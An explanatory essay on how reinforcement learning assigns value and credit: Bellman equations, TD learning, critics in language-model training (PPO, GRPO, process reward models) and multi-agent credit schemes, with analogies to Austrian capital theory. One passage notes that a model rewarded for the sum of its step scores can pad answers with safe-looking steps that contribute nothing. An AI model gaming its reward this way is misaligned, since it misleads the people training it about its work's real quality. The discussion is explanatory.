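The solution is V₁ = 9.1 and V₂ = 8.1. The second state never gives any reward, but nearly all the value of the first passes back to it. Choosing the wrong action for one step in either state would reduce the expected return by 0.72.

Wieser would have recognized this as a system of simultaneous equations, but repeated imputation also solves it. If both values start at zero and we apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, the estimates for the first state run 1, 1.81, 2.54 and so on. Each round after the first removes a tenth of the remaining error, and after fifty rounds the error is below 0.05. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that discounting guarantees this, because each update shrinks the differences between candidate value functions, so they all converge on the same one. Wieser's producers also tried values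 and corrected them, but they had no guarantee of converging.

The two subjects also share a mathematical source. Dreyfus and Freimer (1961), in *A new approach to the duality theory of mathematical programming*, treated the best achievable return as a function of the available inputs and derived the duality theory of linear programming from that function's properties. They noted that their approach resembled *dynamic programming*, the family of methods that solve the Bellman equation.

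### What one key is worth

V\* shows how much value the agent would lose without a key, although it assigns no value to the key itself. As in the three-square maze, the loss depends on whether the agent can replace the key. Here, moving the key one step away lowers the agent's value from 10 to 9, so the key is worth 1. Destroying the only key lowers the agent's value from 10 to 0, so the key is worth 10.

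More generally, losing a key that the agent can replace in n steps lowers the value of its state by 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is about 4.1 when the replacement is five steps away and 8.8 when it is twenty steps away. This exactly matches Böhm-Bawerk's substitution value, with the loss from the delay in place of the bricks' other use.

When there is no replacement, the key and the chest are like the hunter's rifle and cartridge, and an observer who added the two losses would get 20, twice the value of the situation. A spare key would add nothing for an agent that already holds one, because there is only one chest. Menger's loss and the gain from an extra unit therefore differ when someone uses V\* to value a part of a situation, a problem that does not arise when V\* is used to value the whole situation.

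The key's value also depends on the agent's fallback. Suppose the agent can also end the run by leaving through an unlocked door for a reward of 5. The three values become 10, 9 and 5. An irreplaceable key is then worth 5 instead of 10, although neither the key nor the chest has changed.

Some states contain a quantity that comes in small amounts, and then V\* does price one more unit of it. *Why wait?* (2026) compares decisions about the future in biology, economics and machine learning, and works through a case in which a decision-maker owns a growing stock. Think of a farmer with k bushels of corn who eats x of them and sows the rest. Let F(x) be the benefit from eating. At the best plan, an extra bushel in the barn is worth exactly as much as the last bushel eaten. If each extra bushel sown yields h′ bushels next year, the plan also satisfies

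F′(x₀) = γ × h′ × F′(x₁)

where F′ is the benefit from the last bushel eaten, this year on the left and next year on the right. The slope of the value function is then a marginal value in the sense of the farm example, and because the function is smooth, gaining a little corn and losing a little come to the same price per bushel. Keys come whole, so their two figures can stay far apart.

### What exact values guarantee

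An agent acts *greedily* on V\* if it always takes the action with the largest immediate reward plus discounted value of the next state. This behavior is optimal. By the Bellman equation, the value of the current state equals the reward for the greedy action plus the discounted value of the next state. Applying the equation to the next state, and to each state after it, shows that the agent's expected return is V\*. Choosing means by their accurate values therefore doesn't reduce how much of its end the agent can expect to achieve.

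The guarantee requires both terms of the sum. An agent that ranked actions only by the value of the next state would never open the chest. Waiting would leave it in a state worth 10, while opening the chest would end the run and leave nothing more to earn.

A value function applies only to the reward function that produced it. In the planner's program, rewards appear in the total to be maximized and the constraints contain only starts and transitions, so a new reward function doesn't change which patterns of visits are possible. In the dual, the rewards appear in the constraints, so every price may change.

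Suppose someone empties the chest while the door still pays 5. The correct values are now 5 in all three states, and the key is worth nothing. An agent that knows the new rewards but still uses the old values of 10 and 9 will fetch the key, because a state valued at 10 looks better than the 5 from the door. It will then hold the key and wait, earning nothing until it recomputes its values, because waiting one more step appears to be worth 9.

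A small change in reward may change the values without changing the best policy. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) points to linear-programming methods for measuring how sensitive a policy is to such changes. With the chest full again, an agent one step from the key should fetch it if the door's reward is less than 9, and leave at once if the reward is more than 9.

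Computing V\* exactly is possible only in small problems. Van Roy describes how he and Vivek Farias applied the method to Tetris, where the program has far too many constraints to solve. They approximated the value of a position with a weighted sum of 22 features, such as the heights of the columns and the number of holes in the wall, and kept only the constraints for a sample of positions. Players that used these approximate values could clear rows, but the proof of optimality no longer applied to them. The weights on the states also start to matter, because 22 feature weights cannot fit V\* everywhere and the state weights influence where the errors fall.

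### Why a means is worth less than its product

The state in which the agent holds the key is one step from a chest worth 10 and leads to it with certainty, yet its value is only 9. The Austrian economists similarly asked why the inputs to production sell for less than the product. If competition raised the price of seed, tools and labour to the full value of the harvest, nothing would be left as interest on the capital, but in practice something usually is.

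Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital*, answered that means of production are "future commodities". Inputs that will yield 100 bushels of corn next year are worth 100 of next year's bushels, but people value those at only about 95 of this year's. The capitalist who buys the inputs for 95 gains as the future corn becomes present corn. The Bellman equation uses the same arithmetic, and Böhm-Bawerk's figures correspond to a γ of 0.95. The agent's state likewise rises in value from 9 to 10 when it picks up the key.

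He added that time alone doesn't increase the value of inputs, because inputs left idle for a year are still a year away from the harvest. Similarly, an agent's value stays at 9 however many steps it waits beside the key.

Wieser agreed that every capital value comes from discounting a future return, but gave a different reason. He argued that capital physically reproduces itself with a surplus. If goods worth 100 become goods worth 105 within a year, 5 is the net return and only 100 counts as the value of the capital. He held that people normally give present and future wants equal weight, and that time matters only within production. Böhm-Bawerk asked why competition would not raise the value of the inputs to 105 or lower the value of the product to 100. Wieser replied that the gap must last as long as the physical surplus does.

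An MDP represents these two reasons separately, with preference for the present in γ and physical growth in the transitions. The farmer's equation contains both. If an extra bushel sown yields 1.05 bushels, a farmer who follows the best plan, and who both eats and sows some corn, values a bushel today as much as 1.05 bushels next year, whatever γ is. This supports Wieser's claim that growth can produce interest without impatience. γ determines how the farmer divides the corn between eating and sowing. The key doesn't grow, so the whole difference between 9 and 10 comes from γ.

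However, the comparison is only an analogy and does not explain interest, because an MDP takes γ as given. Böhm-Bawerk gave three reasons why present goods are worth more than future ones: people often expect to be better provided for later, they underestimate their future wants, and inputs available now can start longer and more productive processes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that economists treat the discount factor as a feature of a person's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. Discounting keeps endless sums of reward finite and, according to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), makes learning more stable by reducing errors from distant rewards, but neither benefit explains why a later reward should be worth less.

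Another common interpretation treats γ as the probability that the process survives each step. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a machine that makes a decision every hour and has a 70 percent chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a γ of about 0.999998. Böhm-Bawerk called this kind of deduction a premium for risk and distinguished it from interest. For example, he valued one of a hundred tickets for a single £100 prize at £1. The missing 1 in the agent's value of 9 is therefore a risk premium if γ is a survival probability, but closer to interest if γ expresses impatience. The agent's values and behavior are the same under both interpretations.

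A constant γ also assumes more than Böhm-Bawerk's account needs, because it makes the trade-off between two dates depend only on the time between them. *Decoupling Time and Risk* shows that other patterns of discounting lead to preference reversals. Someone may plan to wait an extra week for a larger reward a year from now, then take the smaller one when the day arrives. No fixed rule from states to actions can describe that person, because the best choice depends on how much time has passed.

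The designer's choice of γ also affects how much the value of the agent's state falls when it loses something it could replace. At γ = 0.9, losing a key it can replace in one step lowers that value by 1. At 0.5 the reduction is 5, half the worth of the chest.

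## How values for intermediate states are learned, and how they go wrong

Linear programming finds V\* from a full list of transition probabilities and rewards. A learning agent usually has no such list, so its value estimates start out wrong, and a change in the environment can make them wrong again.

### Learning from the next estimate

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional learning method waits until Saturday and compares all the week's predictions with the weather. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, instead compares each day's prediction with the next day's. If the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50 percent on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday, TD learning raises the prediction for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday.

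For an agent that collects rewards, the rule after each step is

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it has reached. The bracketed term is the *TD error*, the gap between the old estimate and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The *step size* α sets how much of that gap one update closes. The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one observed step in place of the average over all possible steps. Researchers call correcting one estimate with another *bootstrapping*.

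The chest is again worth 10, and γ is 0.9. In state A the agent is one step from the key, and in state B it holds the key, so the correct values are 9 for A and 10 for B. Both estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5.

In the first episode, the agent steps from A to B and receives no reward. B's estimate is still 0, so the target for A is 0.9 × 0 = 0 and A's estimate stays at 0. The agent then opens the chest, and B's estimate moves halfway to its target of 10, reaching 5. In the second episode, the target for A is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so A's estimate rises to 2.25, and B's rises to 7.5. In the third, the target for A is 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, so A's estimate rises to 4.5, and B's rises to 8.75.

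After the agent has fetched the key and opened the chest three times, the estimate for A is only half its correct value, while the estimate for B is seven eighths of its correct value. Value moves back one state per episode. In a longer corridor, a state five steps before B would keep its initial estimate of 0 for five episodes.

Learning from an estimate can give more accurate values than learning from the actual outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game in which a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses nine times in ten. The player reaches that position from a new one and happens to win. A method that learns only from outcomes would rate the new position as a winning one, whereas TD learning correctly rates it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses.

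### Carrying value back faster

An agent can also count several real rewards before it uses an estimate. A *multi-step return* adds up the discounted rewards of the next k steps and then the discounted estimate for the state reached after them. A two-step return from A includes the chest's reward, so the target for A is 9 from the first episode on.

*Eligibility traces* have a similar effect without making the agent wait. Each state has a trace, which is set to 1 when the agent visits the state and is then multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Each TD error changes every state's value in proportion to its trace. With λ at 0.5, A's trace is 0.45 when the agent first opens the chest and the TD error is 10, so A's value rises at once by 0.5 × 0.45 × 10 = 2.25. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step rule, and setting it to 1 gives the same result here as using the full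 return.

| After episode | B | A, one-step rule | A, λ = 0.5 | A, full return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 | 6.19 | 7.88 |

The full return is best in this maze because nothing in the maze is random. In an environment with randomness, the full return depends on chance at every step until the end, so it varies a lot between episodes. A one-step target varies less, but it passes on any error in the estimated value of the next state.

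Traces also give credit to whatever came recently, whether or not it helped. Arumugam and Griffiths compare this to the fallacy of assuming that what follows an event was caused by it, in *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They cite a test in which an agent sees a weather forecast, decides whether to take an umbrella, and then takes a long series of steps that don't affect the outcome. If it rains at the end, the agent is rewarded for having the umbrella and penalized for not having it. They expect standard TD methods to struggle more as the series gets longer. The irrelevant last steps have the largest traces, and the agent needs many repetitions to learn that they make no difference.

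### An empty chest

Suppose the agent has learned the correct values, 10 for B and 9 for A, and someone then empties the chest. Both correct values are now 0. The agent keeps fetching the key, and the one-step rule changes its estimates as follows.

| After episode | B (key held) | A (no key) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.5 |

The first disappointment doesn't change A's value, because B's estimate was still 10 when the agent arrived there. After three episodes, B has lost seven eighths of its value and A only half. The more remote means therefore stays overvalued longest, for the same reason that it was slowest to gain value.

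Suppose the agent could also leave from A through a door that gives a reward of 5. It would make three useless trips to the chest before its estimate for fetching the key fell below 5. If it learned from full returns, that estimate would drop to 4.5 after one trip. A larger step size would also help, and with α at 1 both estimates would reach 0 within two episodes. But each estimate would then reflect only the latest result, which is unreliable when rewards are random.

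### Planners and habits

Kool et al. (2018) distinguish two strategies for estimating values. A *model-free* learner adjusts its estimates gradually from experience, as in the examples above. A *model-based* learner learns a model of the environment's rewards and transitions and uses it to plan. When a model-based agent finds the chest empty, it can set the chest's reward to 0 and recompute both values as 0 before taking another step. However, planning takes more computation, and errors in the model lead to errors in the values.

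Psychologists have run a version of the empty-chest test on animals. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual design. Rodents learn to press a lever for food pellets, some with moderate training and others with much more. The experimenters then make the food undesirable to half of them, either by letting them eat their fill or by teaching them an aversion to it. In the final test, the lever delivers no pellets, so the animals can't learn during it that pressing now brings food they don't want.

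Animals trained to press a lever for food press less once they no longer want the food if their training was moderate, but keep pressing if it was extensive. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits this discovery to Adams and notes that a long series of studies replicated it.

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), explain the result with two brain systems. One stores values, as a TD learner does, and the other computes them from a model. The stored value of pressing the lever changes only when the animal presses it and experiences what follows, so a change in the food alone doesn't affect it. The model-based system derives the value of pressing from the value of the food, so when the food loses value, pressing does too. Daw and colleagues propose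 that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain. Stored values become more reliable with practice, which would explain why extensive training produces habits.

Not every experiment shows a simple progression from planning to habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi et al., 2017) tested separate groups of rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training. The rats were sensitive to the devaluation after 8 days but not after 2 or 16. The account by Daw and colleagues explains why rats were insensitive after 16 days, but not why they were insensitive after 2.

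### Errors in an unchanging environment

Estimates can also be wrong when nothing in the environment has changed. One cause is that many learners use the highest of their action-value estimates as the value of the next state. If the estimates are noisy, the highest is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose a room has ten doors, each worth exactly 5, and the agent's estimates are independent and normally distributed around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten will average about 6.5. The agent then passes this error back to the state before the room, which, with a discount factor of 0.9, it values at about 5.9 instead of 4.5.

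This *maximization bias* grows with the number of options. In the same example, the average overestimate is about 0.6 with two doors, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. An agent can therefore overvalue states that leave many options open, even when the options are equally good, so having more of them gains it nothing.

Hado van Hasselt measured the overestimation bias on simulated roulette in *Double Q-learning* (2010). The player could make any of 170 bets, each losing about 5 cents per dollar on average, or stop playing. After 100,000 rounds of updates, a standard learner valued every one-dollar bet at more than 20 dollars. Van Hasselt's correction keeps two sets of estimates, learned from separate experience, and uses one to choose the best action and the other to value it. An action that the first set overvalues by chance is no more likely than any other to be overvalued in the second.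 The method can instead underestimate values, because the first set sometimes picks an action that isn't the best.

A second cause of error is *function approximation*, in which an agent computes values from features that many states share, as the Tetris players did. Suppose a critic's only input is whether the agent holds a key. Half the time that the agent holds one, it is beside a full chest, and the correct value is 10. The other half, it is in a maze with no chest, and the correct value is 0. The critic's best single estimate is 5, which is wrong in both cases. More experience won't help until the input also includes whether there is a chest.

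Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, measured how well a critic distinguishes similar situations in long tasks. They trained language-model agents on simulated household chores and online shopping. From the same point in a task, they sampled alternative actions and completed the task several times after each one to measure how good it was. The critic's estimates were worse for decisions further from the end of the task. For the most distant third of decisions, its ranking of alternative actions was close to chance.

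Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sparse feedback may account for part of this result, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of approximation. They add a second output that predicts whether the task will succeed, and give it less weight when its predictions are unreliable. This raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points. More general remedies are to give the critic more informative inputs and to train it on full returns, so that it doesn't learn from its own mistaken estimates.

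The third cause is poor coverage, since an agent can't correct its estimates for states it rarely visits. The agent in the earlier example switched to the door when its estimate for fetching the key fell to 4.5. If it always takes the action with the highest estimated value, it will never find out if someone refills the chest.

The usual correction is to try other actions occasionally. Suppose the agent fetches the key in one episode out of ten regardless of its estimates. The first trip lowers its estimate for fetching to 2.8, because B's estimate is still only 1.25 when the agent arrives. It takes three trips, or about thirty episodes, before fetching looks better than the door again.

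Learning from another agent's records makes the problem worse. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained two agents on the same data, which only one of them had collected through its own actions. The other performed much worse. It could overvalue actions that were rare in the data, and it could not try them to correct its estimates. A common remedy is to keep such an agent's actions close to those in its data.

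When a simulator can return to earlier states, researchers can also choose where to collect more experience. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a method that selects states in long language-model tasks and samples extra continuations from them. The method reduced the critic's error faster than choosing states at random, even when the critic's initial values were random.

### Assigning credit in long language-model tasks

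The same problem arises in language models, over much longer sequences. Each *token*, a word or piece of a word, is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that answers to hard competition problems can exceed 30,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Often the only reward is a pass or fail at the end.

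*Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, assigns credit with a learned critic, typically a second copy of the language model that outputs a single number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found two reasons why PPO failed on long mathematical reasoning. One is that, with the usual λ of 0.95 and no discounting, the final reward shrinks by 5 percent for each token it passes on its way back. Only 0.6 percent is left after 100 tokens and practically nothing after 1,000, so the early steps of a long answer have the same problem as state A.

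The critic also started out biased. Developers commonly copied its initial weights from a model trained to score finished answers. That model gave lower scores to less complete text, so the critic's estimates rose as an answer got longer. Early tokens appeared to deserve more credit for the rise than later ones, and the model's answers became shorter. Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic on answers from a fixed policy and set its λ to 1, while leaving the actor's at 0.95. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 5.6 to 49.0. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later method, VAPO, adopted both corrections and outperformed critic-free methods on long reasoning.

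Critics still need careful tuning. *T1* (2026), which trained agents to work in a computer terminal, reports the critic's *explained variance*, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than a constant guess. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, the critic scored −39 when it learned ten times as fast as the actor and +0.11 when it learned twenty times as fast. A critic can also become outdated because the policy keeps changing, a problem that *GRPO-λ* (2025) calls drift. The empty chest had a similar effect, but there the environment changed rather than the agent's behaviour.

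Other methods reward individual steps using a *process reward model*, which scores each step of an answer. Zhang considers this a form of credit assignment. Math-Shepherd, an early example, samples several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. Sampling continuations is harder for agents that use tools, because each one requires running the environment again. AgentPRM instead trains its scorer with TD learning and reports needing an eighth as many samples.

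A model rewarded for the sum of its step scores can add safe-looking steps that contribute nothing, so a method called PURE uses the lowest later score instead of the sum. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trains a model with a frozen critic's estimate as its only reward, so the forecast itself becomes the goal, as a later section discusses.

Zhang also warns that even if a step's score predicts success, the step may not have caused that success. Testing whether it did requires restoring the exact situation before the step, substituting another step and comparing the results. This test is only analogous to Menger's loss rule, because the substitute need not be the best one available.

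### Outcome scores without a critic

Much recent training uses no critic. *Le Critique* (2026) describes a shift toward methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which use less compute and often work better when the critic is poor. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each. The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. As *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) points out, when an answer begins correctly and goes wrong later, GRPO penalizes the correct tokens as much as the mistaken ones.

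GRPO can still distinguish good steps from bad ones when sampled answers start the same way. Suppose four of eight answers share a first step, and three of those four are correct, along with one of the other four. The average reward is 0.5, so without dividing by the standard deviation, each correct answer gets +0.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. The shared step receives +0.5 three times and −0.5 once, for a total of +1. Giving that step a score of 0.75, the success rate of the answers that contain it, would have the same effect. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves this equivalence in general and finds that such overlaps are common in practice.

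*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few sampled attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number increased. More samples average out the noise in GRPO's estimates, but they can't remove the bias that an inaccurate critic introduces in PPO.

GRPO needed more samples in longer tasks. On a simulated pendulum with episodes of 5 actions, it needed 4 attempts per update to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. It needed 256 attempts when episodes lasted 25 actions, and 65,536 when they lasted 200.

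For language-model agents in a computer terminal, PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO at 128 and 512 attempts per update, and the two tied at 2,048. One PPO run at 128 attempts matched GRPO at 512 with about a quarter of the computing time. These results come from one training run per setting, and the critics were given information hidden from the agents, such as the tests used for grading. The results suggest that a critic is most useful when each attempt takes a lot of computation, as it usually does in long tasks.

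### What a model trained without a critic has imputed

GRPO estimates one value, the average reward for the prompt, but discards it after the update. The trained model has a changed policy and no separate value function. If it reliably fetches keys, training has strengthened that tendency because attempts in which the model fetched the key succeeded more often. Training has imputed value to fetching keys by averaging over attempts, but this doesn't show that the model itself represents what a key is worth.

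A language model's internal activity may already carry an estimate of its expected reward. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small predictor that reads this activity, to estimate the model's expected reward on a prompt. The probe was often more accurate than a separate critic as large as the model. However, it gives only one value for the whole prompt, so it doesn't show which steps deserve credit.

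In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for values at intermediate points. Their probes could predict success from less than 1 percent of the units in a layer. Switching off the most predictive 1 percent in one early layer cut a model's score on a mathematics test from 75.2 to 37.0 percent, while switching off random units had almost no effect. Recall of facts changed little.

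Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary, partly because the selected units may overlap with ones that are unusually active for other reasons. A probe can show that information about value is present, but not that the model uses it to choose actions. It also can't show that the information came from reinforcement learning, since a model could learn to recognize promising answers from ordinary text.

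The devaluation experiment suggests a more direct test. Without further training, researchers could tell a trained model that the chest is empty and see whether it still fetches the key. If it stops, whether it pursues the key depends on what it expects from the chest. If it understands the message but still fetches the key, training has probably given it a habit, as happened with the rats that kept pressing the lever.

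## Dividing credit among causes that only work together

Credit passed back through time must still be divided when several causes produce a result together. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) explains that, for a team of agents, credit assignment also means dividing the team's reward among the members. The same problem arises for a single state when an observer asks how much of its value is due to the key and how much to the full chest.

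The simplest scheme gives every agent the whole team reward. A diligent agent then gets a low reward whenever a lazy one spoils the result, so it has trouble learning that its own actions were good. Rewarding each agent only for its own results avoids this, but gives the agents no reason to help each other.

### Paying each agent what the team would lose

A *difference reward* pays an agent the team's result minus the result without that agent. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) writes it as

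Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where z describes what all the agents do, G is the team's reward, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent i's contribution. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who developed the idea, called one version the *wonderful life utility*. According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, the name refers to how the world would have turned out if the agent "had never existed".

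A difference reward is Menger's loss rule with one restriction. Menger let the owner rearrange the remaining inputs after a loss, but a difference reward keeps the other agents' actions fixed. Suppose three agents each control one of Wieser's inputs, and they combine them to make the product, which is worth 10. Without one agent, the other two still try to make the product and fail, so the result is 0 and each agent's difference reward is 10. If the other two could switch to their separate uses, the result without the third agent would be 6, and each agent would get 4, as Menger calculated.

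The payments add up to 30 in the first case and 12 in the second, although the team produces only 10. They still give each agent the right incentive. Suppose one agent can either join the other two or work elsewhere for 3 while they wait. The team gets 10 if the agent joins and 3 if it doesn't, a difference of 7. Without rearrangement, the agent's own reward is also 10 or 3. With rearrangement, it is 10 − 6 = 4 or 3 − 6 = −3. In both cases the agent gains 7 by joining, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does.

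In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), Wolpert and Tumer call a reward scheme *factored* if an agent can't raise its own reward by a change that lowers the team's. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that the scheme stays factored whichever fixed action replaces the agent's own, so the property doesn't depend on exactly what "without the agent" means.

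Wieser's objection to such totals holds when someone has to pay for the inputs out of the product. Training rewards don't have this limit because they are only numbers used to adjust the agents' behavior, so they can add up to 12 or 30 when the team's reward is 10. Only the differences between an agent's possible rewards matter for guiding its choices, and the loss rule gets those right.

Rewarding each agent with a third of the team's result would also be factored, and the rewards would add up to 10. But every agent's reward would vary with everything the others did. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* defines *learnability* as how much an agent's reward depends on its own move, and compares it to a signal-to-noise ratio. Difference rewards usually have much better learnability than a shared team reward, but they can't remove all the noise, because in general no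 factored scheme can make every agent's reward depend only on its own move.

A factored scheme can also leave a team stuck. Suppose Wieser's hunter becomes two agents, one carrying the rifle and the other the cartridge. If both stay at home, neither can gain by going out alone, because the rifle can't kill a tiger without the cartridge. Each agent's reward agrees with the team's, but the team earns nothing until both go out together.

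### Comparing with what an agent usually does

Computing a difference reward requires knowing what would have happened without the agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that this usually takes a separate simulation for every agent. The designer also has to choose a default action to replace the agent's own, and many tasks have no obvious default.

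Their method, COMA, uses a central critic that sees the whole situation during training and estimates the value of any combination of actions. Each agent's credit is the estimated value of what the team did, minus a *counterfactual baseline*. To get the baseline, the critic holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over the actions this agent might have taken, weighted by how often its policy takes them:

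Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

Here u is the team's joint action, u⁻ᵃ is what the others did, u′ runs over agent a's possible actions, and πᵃ(u′) is the probability that it takes action u′.

Suppose each hunter brings its item nine times in ten, and today both did, so the hunt is worth 100. The baseline for the rifle-carrier is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, so its credit is 10. On a day when it leaves the rifle at home and the other hunter brings the cartridge, its credit is 0 − 90 = −90. These credits measure how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behavior. They average to zero over the agent's own choices, so they can't be shares of the hunt's value.

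As with difference rewards, the subtracted term doesn't depend on the action the agent took. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason the baseline doesn't bias learning. The baseline changes the credit for all of an agent's actions by the same amount, so it reduces noise without changing which action gets the most credit.

With only one agent, the baseline is the state value and the formula becomes the advantage function. If one agent controlled both items and brought each independently nine times in ten, it would succeed in 81 percent of hunts. The advantage of bringing both would be 100 − 81 = 19, and the formula would not divide this value between the rifle and the cartridge.

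Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and saw only part of the field. COMA did better on average than other multi-agent actor-critic methods, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that saw everything. It doesn't need extra simulations or a default action, but its credits are only as accurate as the critic.

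### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit in 1953 in which the shares always sum to the total. Contributors are added one at a time, and each one's share is the value it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order.

In Wieser's example, the first input to arrive adds 3, because it can earn that much in its separate use. The second also adds 3. The third makes the joint product possible and raises the total from 6 to 10, so it adds 4. Each input comes first, second and third equally often, so its average contribution is (3 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 3⅓, and the three shares add up to 10. For the rifle and the cartridge, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each gets 50.

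*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) gives the general formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that doesn't include i. Here n is the number of contributors, |C| is the size of the group, and v(C) is what the group can produce by itself. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

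The hunters' credits on a day when both items arrive depend heavily on the comparison:

| Method | What it compares the result with | Rifle-carrier's credit | Both credits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | The rifle-carrier stays at home | 100 | 200 |
| Counterfactual baseline | The rifle-carrier's usual behavior | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value | Every group without the rifle-carrier | 50 | 100 |

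The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the credits to add up to the whole. *Symmetry* gives equal credit to contributors that add the same amount to every group. The *null player* axiom gives no credit to a contributor that never adds anything. *Additivity* requires each contributor's credit for two products together to equal the sum of its credits for each. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) also lists additivity.

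Without additivity, the other three axioms don't determine a unique division. Take Biľo's two inputs, which yield 60 together and could earn 20 and 30 separately. Dividing the 60 in proportion to those separate earnings gives 24 and 36. This rule satisfies the other three axioms for any pair of inputs, provided it divides equally when neither can earn anything alone. Under additivity, the 60 is the sum of 50 that the inputs could earn separately and 10 that needs both, and each part is divided on its own. The inputs receive 20 and 30 from the first part and 5 each from the second, so their Shapley values are 25 and 35.

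Böhm-Bawerk's procedure left that 10 undivided. The Shapley value divides it equally because of symmetry, not because the inputs were found to be equally productive. The linear program for Wieser's three inputs allowed any prices between 3 and 4 that add up to 10. Game theorists call this set of divisions the *core*, meaning that no group of inputs could earn more by itself than its members receive. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm* includes a theorem that the Shapley value always lies in the core if contributors add at least as much to larger groups as to smaller ones. Wieser's example meets this condition, so the axioms select one of the divisions that productivity leaves open.

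The choice also depends on how an observer counts the contributors. If different agents carry the cartridge's case and its bullet, three items are necessary and each gets 33⅓, so the rifle's share falls from 50 although nothing about the hunt has changed. Wieser's complaint about second-best plans applies too, because v(C) includes what groups would earn in plans that nobody carries out.

A division whose shares sum to the team's total can also give an agent the wrong incentive. Suppose an agent can prepare for solo work, which yields 6 alone and 8 with a partner, or for joint work, which yields nothing alone and 10 with the partner. The partner produces nothing alone. The agent's Shapley value is (6 + 8) / 2 = 7 if it prepares for solo work and (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 if it prepares for joint work. An agent that maximizes its Shapley value will prepare for solo work, and the team will get 8 instead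 of 10. Its difference reward would be 8 for solo work and 10 for joint work, so an agent maximizing that would prepare for joint work.

Several recent systems nevertheless use Shapley values to train teams of language models. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes dividing a system's score among its agents this way, with negative credit for agents that make the result worse. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner and its workers on a weighted sum of Shapley-based credit, a shared reward for the team's success, and a reward for using tools well. A shared reward can correct the incentive problem if its weight is large enough. In the example above, adding the team's total to the agent's Shapley value makes joint work the better choice if the total's weight is above 1.

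Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behavior of groups of agents, notes that the calculation requires evaluating every possible group. Ten agents form 1,024 groups, and twenty form about a million. A sequence of 100 actions has about 10³⁰ subsets, so dividing credit among that many actions requires sampling the subsets.

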